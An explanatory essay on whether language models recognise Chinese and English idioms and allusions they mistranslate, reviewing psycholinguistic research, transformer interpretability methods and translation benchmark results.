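# Do language models recognise idioms and allusions that they mistranslate, and could we see it inside them?

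## Idioms, allusions and what happens inside a model that translates them

说曹操，曹操到 (*Shuō Cáo Cāo, Cáo Cāo dào*) is a Chinese saying for when someone turns up just as others are talking about them. Word for word, it means "speak Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives". Cao Cao (155–220) was a warlord who took de facto control of the Han government in its last decades, and popular accounts trace the saying to stories about him. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the saying to illustrate good and bad translation. The better version uses an English counterpart, "Well, speak of the devil", and the worse one is "It is truly speaking Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives".

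The worse version is a literal rendering, which follows the words of the phrase but loses its conventional meaning. If a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) wrote it, we couldn't tell from the English alone whether the model knew the saying, because the same sentence could arise in at least three ways. The model may have processed the phrase only as a remark about a man named Cao Cao. It may have represented the conventional meaning partway through and lost it before producing the English. Or the meaning may have been available to the end and the model kept the Chinese wording anyway, as human translators sometimes do on purpose (the translation theorist Lawrence Venuti called this foreignisation).

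Interpretability research studies the computations inside a trained model, so it offers ways to examine more than the translated sentence. Language models now do a good deal of the world's translating, and Yuan and colleagues describe them as the increasingly dominant approach, so the question also applies to systems in everyday use.

### Idioms, proverbs, allusions and culture-specific items

An idiom is a conventional phrase whose meaning a reader cannot work out from its words. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, give the standard example, "kick the bucket", which can mean "to die" or, literally, to strike a bucket with one's foot. Both kinds of reading occur in real text. The phrase is literal in "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over", and "at sea" can describe a confused student or a sailor. So a translator needs to have memorised the figurative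 reading and to decide from the context whether it applies. The wording of an idiom can also vary, as when "spill the beans" becomes "spill all the beans".

A translator who recognises an idiom must still choose how to translate it. Dankers and colleagues list five options from the translation literature: use an idiom in the other language with the same meaning and similar wording, use one with the same meaning but different wording, copy the original unchanged, paraphrase it, or omit it. "Speak of the devil" is an example of the second. A word-for-word translation can also be right if both languages share the idiom.

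A proverb is a saying, usually a full sentence, that passes on a piece of common wisdom. *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 好马不吃回头草, literally "a good horse doesn't eat the grass behind it", and translates it as advice about a good man who never looks back. The Cao Cao saying has the fixed wording of a proverb but offers no advice, and it works like an idiom. China Daily's short language lesson *一课译词:说曹操,曹操到* (2020) labels it a 俗语, a common saying, and gives an example in which somebody uses it to announce that old Johnson has arrived. A literal translation of that example would name Cao Cao even though Johnson is the one arriving, and an English reader would reasonably wonder who Cao Cao is.

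Other languages name someone or something else in this idiom. Balázsi and Piirainen (2016) discuss a large family of variants, including a French one in which the speaker mentions a wolf and sees its tail. To keep the meaning when translating between these variants, a translator generally has to give up the name or the animal.

A culture-specific item is a broader thing: any word or phrase that depends on knowledge of a particular culture. Yuan and colleagues sort such items into five groups:

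| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Geographic and ecological items | Everest, Yellowstone |
| Material culture | baseball, cowboy hat |
| Social culture and customs | Thanksgiving, Halloween |
| Organisations and institutions | NASA, Harvard University |
| Language symbols | "No pain, no gain" |

Idioms, proverbs and allusions all fall into the last group, along with slang, poetry, wordplay and pop culture. Han and colleagues instead group idioms and proverbs with culture-specific items, such as 站票 (a standing-room-only ticket), as kinds of "culture-loaded expression". The difference is partly a matter of labels, but it affects what a score measures. A model's average on "language symbols" mixes phrases whose translations fail in quite different ways, so it can't be read as a score on allusions.

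An allusion is an indirect reference to a text, person or event that the writer expects the reader to know. Some scholars use the word more narrowly. Tringham, in *Allusions and Cultural References*, limits it to names and key phrases that one literary text takes from another. Both definitions involve the words on the page and what they refer to. *Decision-making in the translation of proper-name allusions*, a study of novice translators working between English and Chinese, describes an allusion as activating two texts at once.

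The Cao Cao saying is both an idiom and an allusion, and knowing one doesn't mean knowing the other. *Speak of Cao Cao*, an entry in a USC folklore collection, records a 19-year-old student from Beijing who calls it a phrase everyone uses but isn't sure where it comes from. She thinks Cao Cao may once have saved someone who spoke his name. She knows the idiom perfectly well and would translate it correctly, despite her weak grasp of the allusion. A model shouldn't have to know more than she does to count as recognising the idiom.

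A purer allusion depends more on its source and is harder to spot. One example is 鸿雁 (*hóngyàn*), which Wang and Di (2026) explain in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* as background to their study of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. In zoology the word means "swan goose", but in Chinese tradition the bird carries letters. That image goes back to the story of Su Wu, a Han diplomat held captive in the north for nineteen years, and of a letter tied to a goose's leg. Wang and Di prefer the translator Xu Yuanchong's "message-bearing swans", although it gets the bird slightly wrong.

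In a poem about someone far from home, "A swan goose crosses the autumn sky" is a good line. Real geese appear in many Chinese poems, so a reader can't tell from the grammar or the sense of the sentence that the word means anything more. Unlike a literal Cao Cao, a literal goose doesn't sound odd in English. Wang and Di reasonably introduce the word as a bird image from ecological culture, so a category of "linguistic" items would miss it.

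People can also recognise an allusion after much of its wording has changed. When Martin Luther King opened his "I Have a Dream" speech with "Five score years ago", his audience recognised Lincoln's "Four score and seven years ago", although the number was different and most of Lincoln's sentence was missing. A translator who writes "a hundred years ago" keeps the number but loses the allusion. In David Lodge's novel *Nice Work*, a character asks after "the Hillman Imps of yesteryear", replacing the snows in François Villon's line with a small British car. A list of fixed phrases will catch "kick the bucket" and most of its variants, but it will miss an allusion like Lodge's.

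Human translators also have trouble with allusions. Leppihalme, in *Translating Allusions*, looked at seven novels translated into Finnish and found that the translators favoured "minimum change", a low-effort strategy that stays close to the original wording. This works when readers of both languages know the source, but otherwise the translation loses the allusion's effect. Responses from actual readers showed that they sometimes missed the meaning. Leppihalme calls such places "culture bumps".

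Allusions are also harder to label reliably than idioms, which complicates experiments. A dictionary gives an idiom's meaning, and a few sentences of context usually show whether a writer is using it figuratively. But whether a line alludes to another text can depend on what the author had in mind, and critics disagree about that.

### How a transformer turns a sentence into a translation

Nearly all current translation systems are transformers, a type of neural network that represents a text as a row of vectors (lists of numbers). The software first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model treats as units. The saying might be split as 说 / 曹操 / ， / 曹操 / 到, though another model's vocabulary might split the name 曹操 in two. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table learned in training. These starting vectors contain no information about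 the saying as a whole, because 到, "arrive", gets the same one here as in a sentence about a train.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen in a large model. A layer doesn't replace the vector at a position. It reads the vector *x*, computes two contributions and adds them on:

*x*(new) = *x* + *a* + *m*

Here *a* comes from a step called attention, and *m* comes from the feed-forward network, a small network that follows it. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds is available to all later layers, unless something later cancels or obscures it. The model's activations are the numbers inside it at a given layer and position while it processes a particular text.

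Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes positive weights, summing to one, over the positions it can draw on. It uses these weights to average vectors derived from those positions, then applies one more learned transformation and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. Through them, the vector at 到 can take in information from the opening 说 and the repeated name, and so come to differ from the vector at 到 when it describes the arriving train. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It can add information that appears nowhere in the sentence, for instance that this combination of words means someone has turned up just as they were being talked about.

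After the last layer the model has to produce a word. It compares the final vector at the last position with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token *w* a score *s*(*w*). A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*w*) = exp(*s*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*v*)), where the sum runs over all tokens *v*

The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. Suppose the English so far is "Well, speak". If the next token is "of", the translation will probably continue with "the devil", but if it is "Cao", it probably won't. If "Cao" scores 0.5 higher than "of", it is only about 1.6 times as likely. But greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, will choose "Cao" every time, just as it would if "of" were a thousand times less likely. Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding for most of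 the open models they tested. This is sensible for a benchmark because it makes runs repeatable, but the output doesn't show when another token was almost chosen. The first wrong token also becomes part of the input for the next step, so a small difference in scores can decide the rest of the sentence.

Experiments on idioms have used two kinds of transformer. Older dedicated translation systems have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole source sentence, with attention running in both directions, and the decoder generates the translation while drawing on the encoder's output through cross-attention. Dankers and colleagues studied systems of this type, with six layers in each half, translating from English into seven European languages. Today's general language models mostly have a single stack of layers that processes the instruction, the Chinese sentence and the English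 translation as one text. Attention in these models runs only from later tokens to earlier ones.

This affects where to look for signs of recognition. In an encoder, even the first 曹操 can reflect the complete saying. In a general language model, the first 曹操 comes before nearly everything that makes the phrase a saying, so the search should concentrate on 到 and the tokens after it. The older design also separates reading from writing, so whatever the encoder contains about the phrase was there before the first word of the translation. The advantage of a general language model is that it can also answer questions. An experimenter can ask it what 说曹操，曹操到 means and compare the answer with its translation, which is impossible with a system that only translates. Findings about one kind of model don't automatically carry over to the other.

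### Four instruments

The methods below require access to a model's activations, and companies that offer a model only as an online service generally don't provide that access. Most of the work therefore uses models whose weights anyone can download.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from an activation. To build one for idioms, a researcher collects sentences that use them figuratively and literally, records the activation at a chosen layer and position for each sentence, and trains the classifier to tell the two uses apart. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and check whether it exceeds a threshold. If the probe works on new sentences, the activation contains information that distinguishes the two uses, but the model may not rely on it.

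A lens turns the activation at each layer into a ranked list of words, in the simplest case by applying the model's own final scoring step early. If "devil" rose up the list in the middle layers and then dropped before the translation reached "Cao Cao", that would suggest the meaning was briefly available and then lost.

In a knockout experiment, researchers replace a component's activation with zero or an average and observe what the model can no longer do. If switching off one attention head made the model translate "speak of the devil" literally but did not change its translations of ordinary sentences, that head might help the model process the saying. But removing a component can also disrupt other parts of the model, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to idioms.

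Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. One run might process the Cao Cao saying and the other 说刘备，刘备到, the same sentence with Cao Cao's name replaced by that of his rival Liu Bei. If copying a single vector from the first run into the second raised the score of "of the devil", then that vector carried something the translation depends on. Choosing the second sentence takes care, because a Chinese reader might take the Liu Bei version as a joke on the original, which would make it an allusion too.

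## What it could mean for a model to recognise a phrase

Suppose a probe trained on a model can distinguish figurative uses of "kick the bucket" from literal ones, but the model translates the figurative ones word for word. Two researchers might agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether the model recognised the idiom, because they mean different things by "recognise". The word can mean at least four things: binding the words into a unit, marking the phrase as special, retrieving its meaning or source, and using that meaning in the translation.

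### Binding, marking, retrieval and use

*Binding* means the model treats the words of a phrase as one unit. If it does, the words should affect one another more than in an ordinary phrase. For example, what the model computes at "bucket" should depend much more on "kick" in "kick the bucket" than on "paint" in "paint the bucket".

A phrase can be a unit without being figurative. "Knife and fork" means a knife and a fork, but English speakers know it as a set phrase, in that order. Siyanova-Chanturia and Sonbul (2025), in *The processing of multi-word expressions*, describe an experiment that recorded electrical activity in readers' brains. The last word of phrases like this one produced a larger response after about 300 milliseconds than the last word of control phrases. Earlier work had found a similar response to the last word of Italian idioms, and both teams took it as a sign that the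 word had matched a stored template. So evidence that a reader or a model treats a phrase as a unit doesn't show by itself that they take it figuratively.

It is tempting to test for binding by checking whether a model can complete the phrase, but common phrases are easy to complete whether or not anything special happens inside. Socolof, O'Donnell and Wagner (2025), in *The Idiom Processing Advantage is Explained By Surprisal*, make a similar point about people. The surprisal of a word *w* after a context *c* measures how unexpected it is:

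surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *p*(*w* | *c*)

In one study, 75 people read sentences containing phrases such as "struck a chord", along with literal phrases that shared the verb or the noun ("struck the town", "played a chord"). Surprisal, estimated with GPT-3, averaged 2.94 bits for the nouns in the idioms and 6.28 bits for those in the literal phrases, a gap that corresponds to a tenfold difference in probability. This greater predictability largely explained why people read the idioms faster. A fair test of binding therefore needs comparison phrases that are as predictable as the idioms.

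*Marking* means registering that a phrase isn't meant literally, or that it comes from another text. The evidence would be a difference in activations that separates figurative from literal uses, including uses of phrases that were not in the probe's training data. Marking doesn't require knowing what the phrase means. Someone who hears that a baker in London is "carrying coals to Newcastle" will gather that no coal is involved, but may not know that the phrase means taking something to a place that already has plenty of it. Dankers and colleagues cite a similar result for BERT, a language model from 2018, which was better at detecting that words had shifted from their literal meaning than at inferring what they implied.

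Some idioms stand out because they combine words oddly. *A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research* (Flor, Liu and Feldman, 2025) contrasts "break the ice", which people can do literally, with "shoot the breeze", which they can't. A model could mark the second phrase because shooting and breezes don't go together, without having learned the idiom, so phrases like "break the ice" are a better test of whether it recognises idioms.

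*Retrieval* means that the model has the idiom's conventional meaning, or the allusion's source, available while it processes the sentence. To show this, a researcher would need to find evidence specific to the phrase, such as something about dying for "kick the bucket" and something about secrets for "spill the beans", not just a general signal for "idiom". Psychologists already distinguish knowing an idiom's meaning from being familiar with it. Flor and colleagues explain that studies ask people how often they have met an idiom and, separately, whether they know what it means.

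Knowing an idiom's meaning also differs from retrieving it in time. *Native speakers kick buckets, but learners kick doors* (Milburn, Vulchanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on second-language speakers and describes a gap between what they know about an idiom's meaning and how quickly they can retrieve the phrase. A model that defines an idiom correctly when asked must have stored something about it, but it may not have retrieved the meaning while translating.

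*Use* means that the retrieved meaning affects the translation. Evidence of use has to be causal. If an experimenter changes the retrieved meaning inside the model, the translation should change too. Retrieval can happen without use. For example, a translator who knows the Cao Cao saying may still write "speak Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives" because a textbook needs a word-for-word gloss.

A correct translation isn't enough to show use. Arabic has a direct equivalent of "wash their dirty linen in public", so a system that had never registered the phrase as an idiom could translate it correctly word by word. The presence of a meaning also doesn't prove that the model bound the words together. In one study that Milburn and colleagues discuss, learners of Spanish were better at explaining idioms such as *está colgando de un hilo* ("he's hanging on by a thread") when the surrounding text helped, so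 some of them may have worked out the meaning on the spot. Although the four senses form a natural order, an experiment has to measure each one separately.

### Five causes of the same literal rendering

With the four senses kept apart, a literal translation of the Cao Cao saying has at least five possible causes.

| Cause | Bound and marked? | Meaning retrieved? | Why the English is literal |
|---|---|---|---|
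| No unit formed | No | No | The model translates the words in their ordinary senses |
| Meaning unknown | Yes | No | The model has nothing to put in place of the words |
| Meaning outweighed | Yes | Yes | The literal wording gets the higher score |
| No way to express it | Yes | Yes | The model lacks suitable wording in the target language |
| Translation policy | Yes | Yes | Instructions or training favour the source's wording |

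A model could also bind the words of a phrase into a unit but read them literally, as people do with "knife and fork". Its translation would be the same as if it had not bound them, although a probe for binding would succeed.

If a model lacks the meaning of a phrase, staying close to the original wording is a sensible fallback, which human translators also use. Supplying the meaning should then help. Flor and colleagues mention IdiomKB, a merged collection of English, Chinese and Japanese idioms built to improve translation by large language models. Such a collection would give no new information to a model that had already retrieved the meaning, although the reminder might still change its translation scores.

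People can also retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning and still have the literal reading outweigh it. *As easy as cake or a piece of pie?* (Carrol and Segaert, 2023) describes research on patients with mild Alzheimer's disease who had to match idioms to pictures. They did badly when choosing between the figurative meaning and the literal one, but much better when an unrelated picture replaced the literal one, or when they could explain the idiom in words. This suggests they still knew the meanings but had trouble ignoring the literal alternative. Something similar is possible in a language model, since *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that both readings stay available inside the models studied.

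It's less clear how often a model would represent an idiom's meaning but be unable to express it. It could nearly always paraphrase, such as with "he turned up just as we were talking about him". This explanation for a mistranslation is more plausible if the model writes the target language poorly, or if the phrase is an allusion. An English translator can write "wild goose" or "letter", but no ordinary English word suggests both, as 鸿雁 does to a reader who knows the story of Su Wu.

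A model's "policy" doesn't have to involve an intention. A model trained on the work of translators who keep foreign images will tend to keep them too, and a user can ask for the same thing in the instructions. It is hard to distinguish a policy of keeping the image from a case where the literal reading outweighs the idiomatic one, because a literal token gets the highest score in both. A policy should affect idioms in general, whereas the balance between two readings should vary from phrase to phrase. Changing the instruction to "make this sound natural in English" wouldn't show which was responsible, since it could reverse a policy or just shift the balance where the two readings were close. Telling all five causes apart requires both measurements inside the model and changes to its input.

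### Do people read idioms whole or word by word?

Binding might seem to rule out word-by-word reading, because "kick the bucket" would be either one long word meaning "die" or a verb with an object. Psychologists spent decades studying a version of this question.

Bobrow and Bell (1973) are usually cited for the *literal-first* view, on which people try the literal meaning first and, if it doesn't fit the context, turn to the figurative one. In *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, Swinney and Cutler (1979) timed people deciding whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases, and found that they were faster with idioms than with matched ordinary phrases. Swinney and Cutler proposed that the mind stores idioms much as it stores words. *Cognitive and Personality Components Underlying Spoken Idiom Comprehension in Context* (2018) describes their theory as a kind of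 race in which both readings start at the first word, and the idiomatic one finishes sooner because looking up a meaning takes less time than building one.

A third view, *direct access*, holds that people can understand the figurative meaning without first working out the literal one. Gibbs (1980), in *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation*, had students read short stories that ended in sentences such as "He's singing a different tune". The sentence described a singer on the radio in one story and President Carter changing his mind on the military budget in another. The students then judged whether a paraphrase was correct. Reading the sentence and judging the paraphrase took 3.4 seconds on average when the meaning was idiomatic and 4.3 seconds when it was literal. This is evidence against a compulsory literal stage, which should have made the idiomatic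 uses slower.

But speed doesn't show that the individual words play no part, and slips of the tongue are some evidence that they do. In experiments by Cutting and Bock (1997), people read two phrases together and then had to say one of them. Sometimes they blended the two, as in "meet the bucket maker", from "meet your maker" and "kick the bucket". The errors tended to swap nouns for nouns and verbs for verbs, which would be surprising if each idiom were a single block of sound. Even "kick the bucket" keeps some of its verb's meaning, since people find it suitable for a quick death but not a slow one, according to research that Milburn and colleagues cite.

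Sprenger, Levelt and Kempen (2006), in *Lexical access during the production of idiomatic phrases*, found that speakers process an idiom both as a whole and word by word. Participants produced Dutch idioms, and literal phrases containing the same nouns, while hearing other words. Hearing a word from the phrase sped up the idioms more than the literal phrases. In English, "road" would speed up "hit the road" more than "clean the road". Sprenger and colleagues suggest that "road" activates an entry for the whole idiom, which then activates "hit", while nothing in memory links "clean" to "road". In another experiment, people who were about to say the last word of an idiom were quicker to name things related to that word's literal meaning. So the idiom has its own entry in memory, but that entry is linked to the ordinary words and using it also activates their literal meanings.

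This is a *hybrid* view, as are most current theories in some form, and they differ mainly on timing. On the configuration hypothesis, people read literally until the words so far identify the idiom, a point called the "key", and then retrieve its meaning. Another proposal in the review by Milburn and colleagues is that people retrieve the whole phrase early and analyse its parts later, when they fit the meaning into the sentence. Their own eye-tracking experiment gave suggestive evidence that learners rely more on the individual words than native speakers do.

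None of this shows how a transformer works, and Dankers and colleagues say they don't expect one to process idioms as people do. But there is even less reason to expect a transformer to use only one of the two kinds of processing, because its residual stream can carry the ordinary meanings of the words alongside the meaning of the phrase. Finding the literal meaning of "bucket" in a model's activations is therefore no evidence against binding. It also means little that word-level information comes first, since the starting vectors contain nothing else. It is a separate question whether the model then builds a literal reading of the *whole phrase* before it retrieves the figurative one.

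### Hard cases

The literal translation of "he kicked the bucket and it fell over" is correct, but a model that knows the idiom might still retrieve "die" while translating. People seem to do this. Gibbs describes a "double-take", in which listeners consider the idiomatic meaning before rejecting it. In one of Gibbs's experiments, the prompt "reveal secret" helped people remember "You can let the cat out of the bag" about equally well whether they had heard it in its idiomatic or its literal sense. That fits a double-take, although people might instead have thought of the idiom only when they saw the prompt, and then remembered hearing it the day before.

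Marking can therefore mean either that the phrase *is* an idiom or that the writer is using it as one *here*. Flor and colleagues note that psychologists' datasets mostly describe idioms in general, while computational ones often label individual uses. A probe trained on a list of idioms and a list of ordinary phrases might fire on the fallen bucket, correctly detecting the idiom but missing that the phrase is literal in that sentence. To test the second kind of marking, researchers need literal and figurative uses of the same idioms.

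An invented saying causes a different problem. "A wet goat buys no lantern" sounds like a proverb because it mentions an animal and seems to give general advice, but it has no conventional meaning. A model might reasonably mark it as non-literal and could probably explain it fluently, but it would have to construct the explanation because there is no meaning to retrieve. Human reading times suggest a way to tell construction from retrieval. In research that Carrol and Segaert summarise, people read completely unfamiliar idioms more slowly than literal paraphrases. They read these idioms faster when they were transparent, meaning that readers could see why the idiom meant what it did. Transparency made no such difference for idioms they knew. If a model explains idioms well only when the wording offers a clue, it may be guessing, so a test of retrieval should include opaque idioms as well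 as invented ones.

A pupil can recite "Four score and seven years ago" as a fixed sequence of words, and name Lincoln as the source, without knowing that a score is twenty. The student from Beijing understood the Cao Cao saying well enough to use it but did not know its origin. A model that continues Lincoln's sentence perfectly has shown only that it remembers the words, so experiments on allusions need to score knowledge of the source and knowledge of the meaning separately.

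Changing one word destroys some idioms but not others. Gibbs, Nayak and colleagues (1989), in *Speakers' assumptions about the lexical flexibility of idioms*, point out that "fastened his lips" can still mean "said nothing", like "buttoned his lips", but "kicked the pail" no longer means "died". Readers may also need time to notice a change. Carrol and Segaert tracked the eyes of 47 native speakers as they read idioms such as "play with fire", altered versions such as "play with acid", and literal phrases such as "play with toys". At first people read the altered versions much like the other phrases, but they went back to them more often and spent longer on them overall. Carrol and Segaert think the readers probably began with a literal reading and revised it when the rest of the sentence didn't fit.

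An allusion may depend on a change to the original wording. A reader who gets the joke in "the Hillman Imps of yesteryear" has to think of snow, which the text never mentions. A demanding test for a model could therefore look for information about the missing word. In a general language model, we would look at "yesteryear" or later. Even then, "snows" might appear only because it so often goes with "of yesteryear". Information about Villon or the poem would be stronger evidence that the model had retrieved the source.

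Two translators might both choose to translate a Chinese saying literally, as "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives". One keeps the name because the scene makes the meaning clear, and would otherwise have written "speak of the devil". The other keeps every Chinese image as a rule. Both know the saying, but only the first *uses* its meaning in the sense defined above, because the second would write the same words whatever the saying meant. A literal translation can therefore count as use if a different meaning would have changed it. If an experimenter altered a model's internal representation of the meaning and the translated phrase stayed the same, it would still be worth checking the surrounding sentences, because translators who keep a foreign image often add an explanation there.

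## Knowing a phrase when asked and mistranslating it anyway

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows a phrase it has mistranslated is to ask it what the phrase means. If it can explain the phrase, ignorance doesn't fully account for the mistake. Researchers can run this test even on commercial systems.

Yuan and colleagues made this comparison with CanMT, their collection of sentences that contain culture-specific items, taken from novels such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and *The Great Gatsby*. It covers 12 translation directions, with 95 to 166 sentences in each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each translation from 1 to 7 on five dimensions. The most relevant here is contextual accuracy, which measures whether the translated item keeps the author's meaning. The others are cultural adaptation (whether the item works for the new readers), functional equivalence (whether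 the sentence still does its job, such as criticising someone), fidelity to the literal content, and naturalness. Contextual accuracy was lowest for "language symbols", the group that includes idioms and allusions, at 4.39, and highest for geographic and ecological items, at 5.03.

To test whether models knew each item, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a four-option question asking for its best translation in that sentence. The wrong options had to be worded similarly to the right one but have an incompatible meaning. The researchers then separated the sentences for which a model answered every question correctly from the rest. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, contextual accuracy averaged 5.02 on the first group and 4.34 on the second. All seven models in this comparison scored higher on the first group, by 0.53 to 0.78 points.

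Knowledge probably accounts for some of that difference, but the sentences themselves might too. A sentence with three items gives a model three chances to get a question wrong, and a confusing sentence could cause both a wrong answer and a bad translation. The second group still averaged 4.34, and a 4 on this scale means the translation conveys the item's basic meaning, so models often translated items passably after failing a question about them.

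Conversely, and more importantly here, some translations scored below 4 even when the model had answered every question correctly. Yuan and colleagues describe the share of such translations as "non-negligible" and call the problem the "knowledge-application gap". Their example is a Chinese sentence that says women all have one 心眼 (*xīnyǎn*, literally "heart-eye"), and then that nobody can change a woman's mind once she has made it up. When asked how to translate 心眼, the model chose "stubbornness" over "eyes in one's heart", "inner wisdom" and "mind's eye", but its translation began "Women are all heart-eyed".

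A reader who had never seen 心眼 could choose "stubbornness" from the clue about changing her mind in the second half of the Chinese sentence. The model may therefore have worked out the meaning only when it had to choose between four options, so this example doesn't clearly show that it knew the phrase and failed to apply that knowledge when translating.

Yuan and colleagues also had five strong models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, produce two more translations of the sentences they had scored worst on. Between 42% and 51% of the low scores for contextual accuracy stayed at 3 or below on all three attempts, and in the remaining cases at least one attempt scored higher. A model that translates an item acceptably once in three tries presumably has the knowledge it needs, and the bad translation may have been only slightly more probable than a good one.

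Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. GPT-5-nano agreed with human scorers about as well as two humans agreed with each other, but neither agreement was high. Kendall's τ for contextual accuracy was about 0.45 in both cases, where 1 means two rankings match perfectly and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. That is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of sentences, but less reliable for deciding whether a model failed on a particular sentence.

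### Explaining the phrase first

*Aligning Translation-Specific Understanding to General Understanding in Large Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap earlier in GPT-3.5, using sentences that several translation systems had handled badly. For each of six translation directions, a senior translator marked the mistranslated words and phrases in 100 sentences. GPT-3.5 then explained each marked word or phrase, and the translator judged whether the explanation was right.

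The translators found 179 mistranslations, and GPT-3.5 correctly explained 48 of them (27%), ranging from 16% for Chinese to English to 32% for Estonian to English. The counts are small (the 16% is 4 out of 25), each direction had only one translator, and the errors involved difficult words of all kinds as well as idioms. Still, the model couldn't correctly explain most of what it mistranslated, so lack of knowledge was the more common problem. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Newer models know more, so they should make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may involve things they can explain.

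Huang and colleagues also tested a way to reduce these mistakes. The model drafts a translation, lists the words it may have mistranslated, explains them in the target language and revises the draft. This fixed between 71% and 88% of the mistakes on phrases that the model could explain. In most of the other cases, the model had the meaning but never listed the word as difficult, which is a failure of marking in the terms used earlier.

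Explanations in the target language helped more than explanations in the source language. This suggests that an English explanation of a Chinese phrase works both by helping the model recall the meaning and by supplying English words to use.

Yuan and colleagues tested a similar two-step remedy, in which the model first listed the culture-specific items with explanations and suggested translations, then translated the sentence with that list available. They report consistent improvements. Their table isn't entirely clear about what it compares, but it most plausibly splits the sentences, as before, by whether the model had answered the questions correctly. On that reading, contextual accuracy for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, rose by 0.16 to 0.32 points on a seven-point scale where the model had answered correctly, and by 0.07 to 0.19 where it hadn't. Llama-3-8B didn't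 improve. The larger gain on known items is what we'd expect if the Qwen models had knowledge they weren't applying, though even the largest gain is modest.

Giving a model the meaning of an idiom doesn't guarantee good wording either. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) tested whether models could produce an idiom that matched one in another language, with or without an English definition of the original. The definitions improved results consistently, but only to a limited extent. The task is harder than ordinary translation, where a plain paraphrase would do, but it shows that finding an equivalent idiom is a separate difficulty from knowing what the original means.

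### What human judges found

Wang and Di had eight models translate 500 short passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber* into Japanese, 100 from each of five cultural categories. Sixteen judges scored the translations. Half were native speakers of Chinese and half of Japanese, and each group had equal numbers of graduate students and professors. The judges also scored a published translation by Ito Sohei, without knowing which version was his.

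| Category | Average of eight models (out of 5) | Ito's translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material culture | 3.87 | 4.39 | 0.52 |
| Ecology | 3.82 | 4.33 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 3.64 | 4.23 | 0.59 |
| Linguistic items | 3.47 | 4.17 | 0.70 |
| Society | 3.40 | 4.23 | 0.83 |

The models and Ito all scored lowest in the linguistic category, which includes idioms and proverbs. Part of the difficulty is therefore in the material, but the models also fell further behind Ito there than they did on food, clothing or plants. The best model overall, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 3.89, against 4.27 for Ito.

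The judges' backgrounds affected their scores. The four groups generally differed by less than half a point on accuracy, fluency and cultural appropriateness, but by nearly a full point on readability for some of the weaker models. Students gave Ito's translation 3.70 for readability, below some of the models, while professors gave it 4.52. In interviews, the professors said they wanted language that suited an old novel, even if it was harder to read. Chinese judges also cared more about faithfulness to the source culture, and Japanese judges about how the translation worked in Japanese. A literal rendering that keeps a Chinese image could please one judge and annoy another, so a low score isn't a reliable sign that the model missed the meaning.

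Automatic scores could not replace the human scores because the two barely correlated on individual passages, even with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the judges. Unlike the judge in CanMT, these two had no published translation for comparison, but Yuan and colleagues found that a reference translation improved agreement with humans only slightly.

Wang and Di didn't ask the models what the phrases meant, but some of the translations hint at whether the models knew. In one passage, people outside a room hear 称三赞四, literally "praising three and extolling four", and 恨五骂六, "hating five and cursing six". The numbers are rhetorical, and the phrases mean a lot of praise and a lot of abuse. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the numbers and conveyed the sense. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the speakers praised three people and commended four. GPT-4.1 also kept the numbers, but put each phrase in quotation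 marks, and Claude Sonnet 4 added a word meaning "as if".

Human translators do this with wording they know to be odd or borrowed. The two models may have detected that the phrases were unusual without retrieving their meanings, although a few punctuation marks are weak evidence of this.

Newer models are also weak at translating idioms. Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Be My Cheese?*, had native speakers of 15 languages score how well seven models, including GPT-5, translated English marketing emails. Idioms averaged 1.65 out of 3 and puns 1.45, compared with 2.20 for references to holidays. The models also left idioms in English more often than any other kind of item. A human translator can do this too, but it is rarely a good choice in an advertisement. The study used only four idioms per language, and its averages include some models much weaker than GPT-5. None of the studies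 in this section tested models released in late 2026, so their error rates may overstate how often the best current systems fail.

### Literal by default

Some literal renderings may come from a policy of staying close to the source. Yuan and colleagues looked for this by giving models three kinds of instruction. The default asked only for a translation, the "semantic" one asked the model to stay close to the original wording, and the "communicative" one allowed it to adapt idioms and cultural items so that the result would read naturally.

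For most models, the default translations resembled the semantic ones more than the communicative ones, at several levels of output randomness. Someone who types "translate this" gets roughly what they would get by asking for a close translation. This default may explain some literal renderings.

The communicative instruction made translations more natural but did little to improve their contextual accuracy. GPT-4o's naturalness score rose from 4.61 to 4.94, while its contextual accuracy went from 5.03 to 5.02. No model's contextual accuracy rose by more than 0.08, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell by 0.21. This counts against the idea that models generally have the right meaning available but fail to use it because they translate too faithfully. If that were the main problem, the instruction should have recovered many of the lost meanings.

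It doesn't rule the idea out for idioms, because the averages also cover items such as place names, where a freer style can't help much and might do harm. Scores for idioms alone under each instruction would be more informative. The semantic and communicative instructions, unlike the default one, also told the model that it was an award-winning literary translator.

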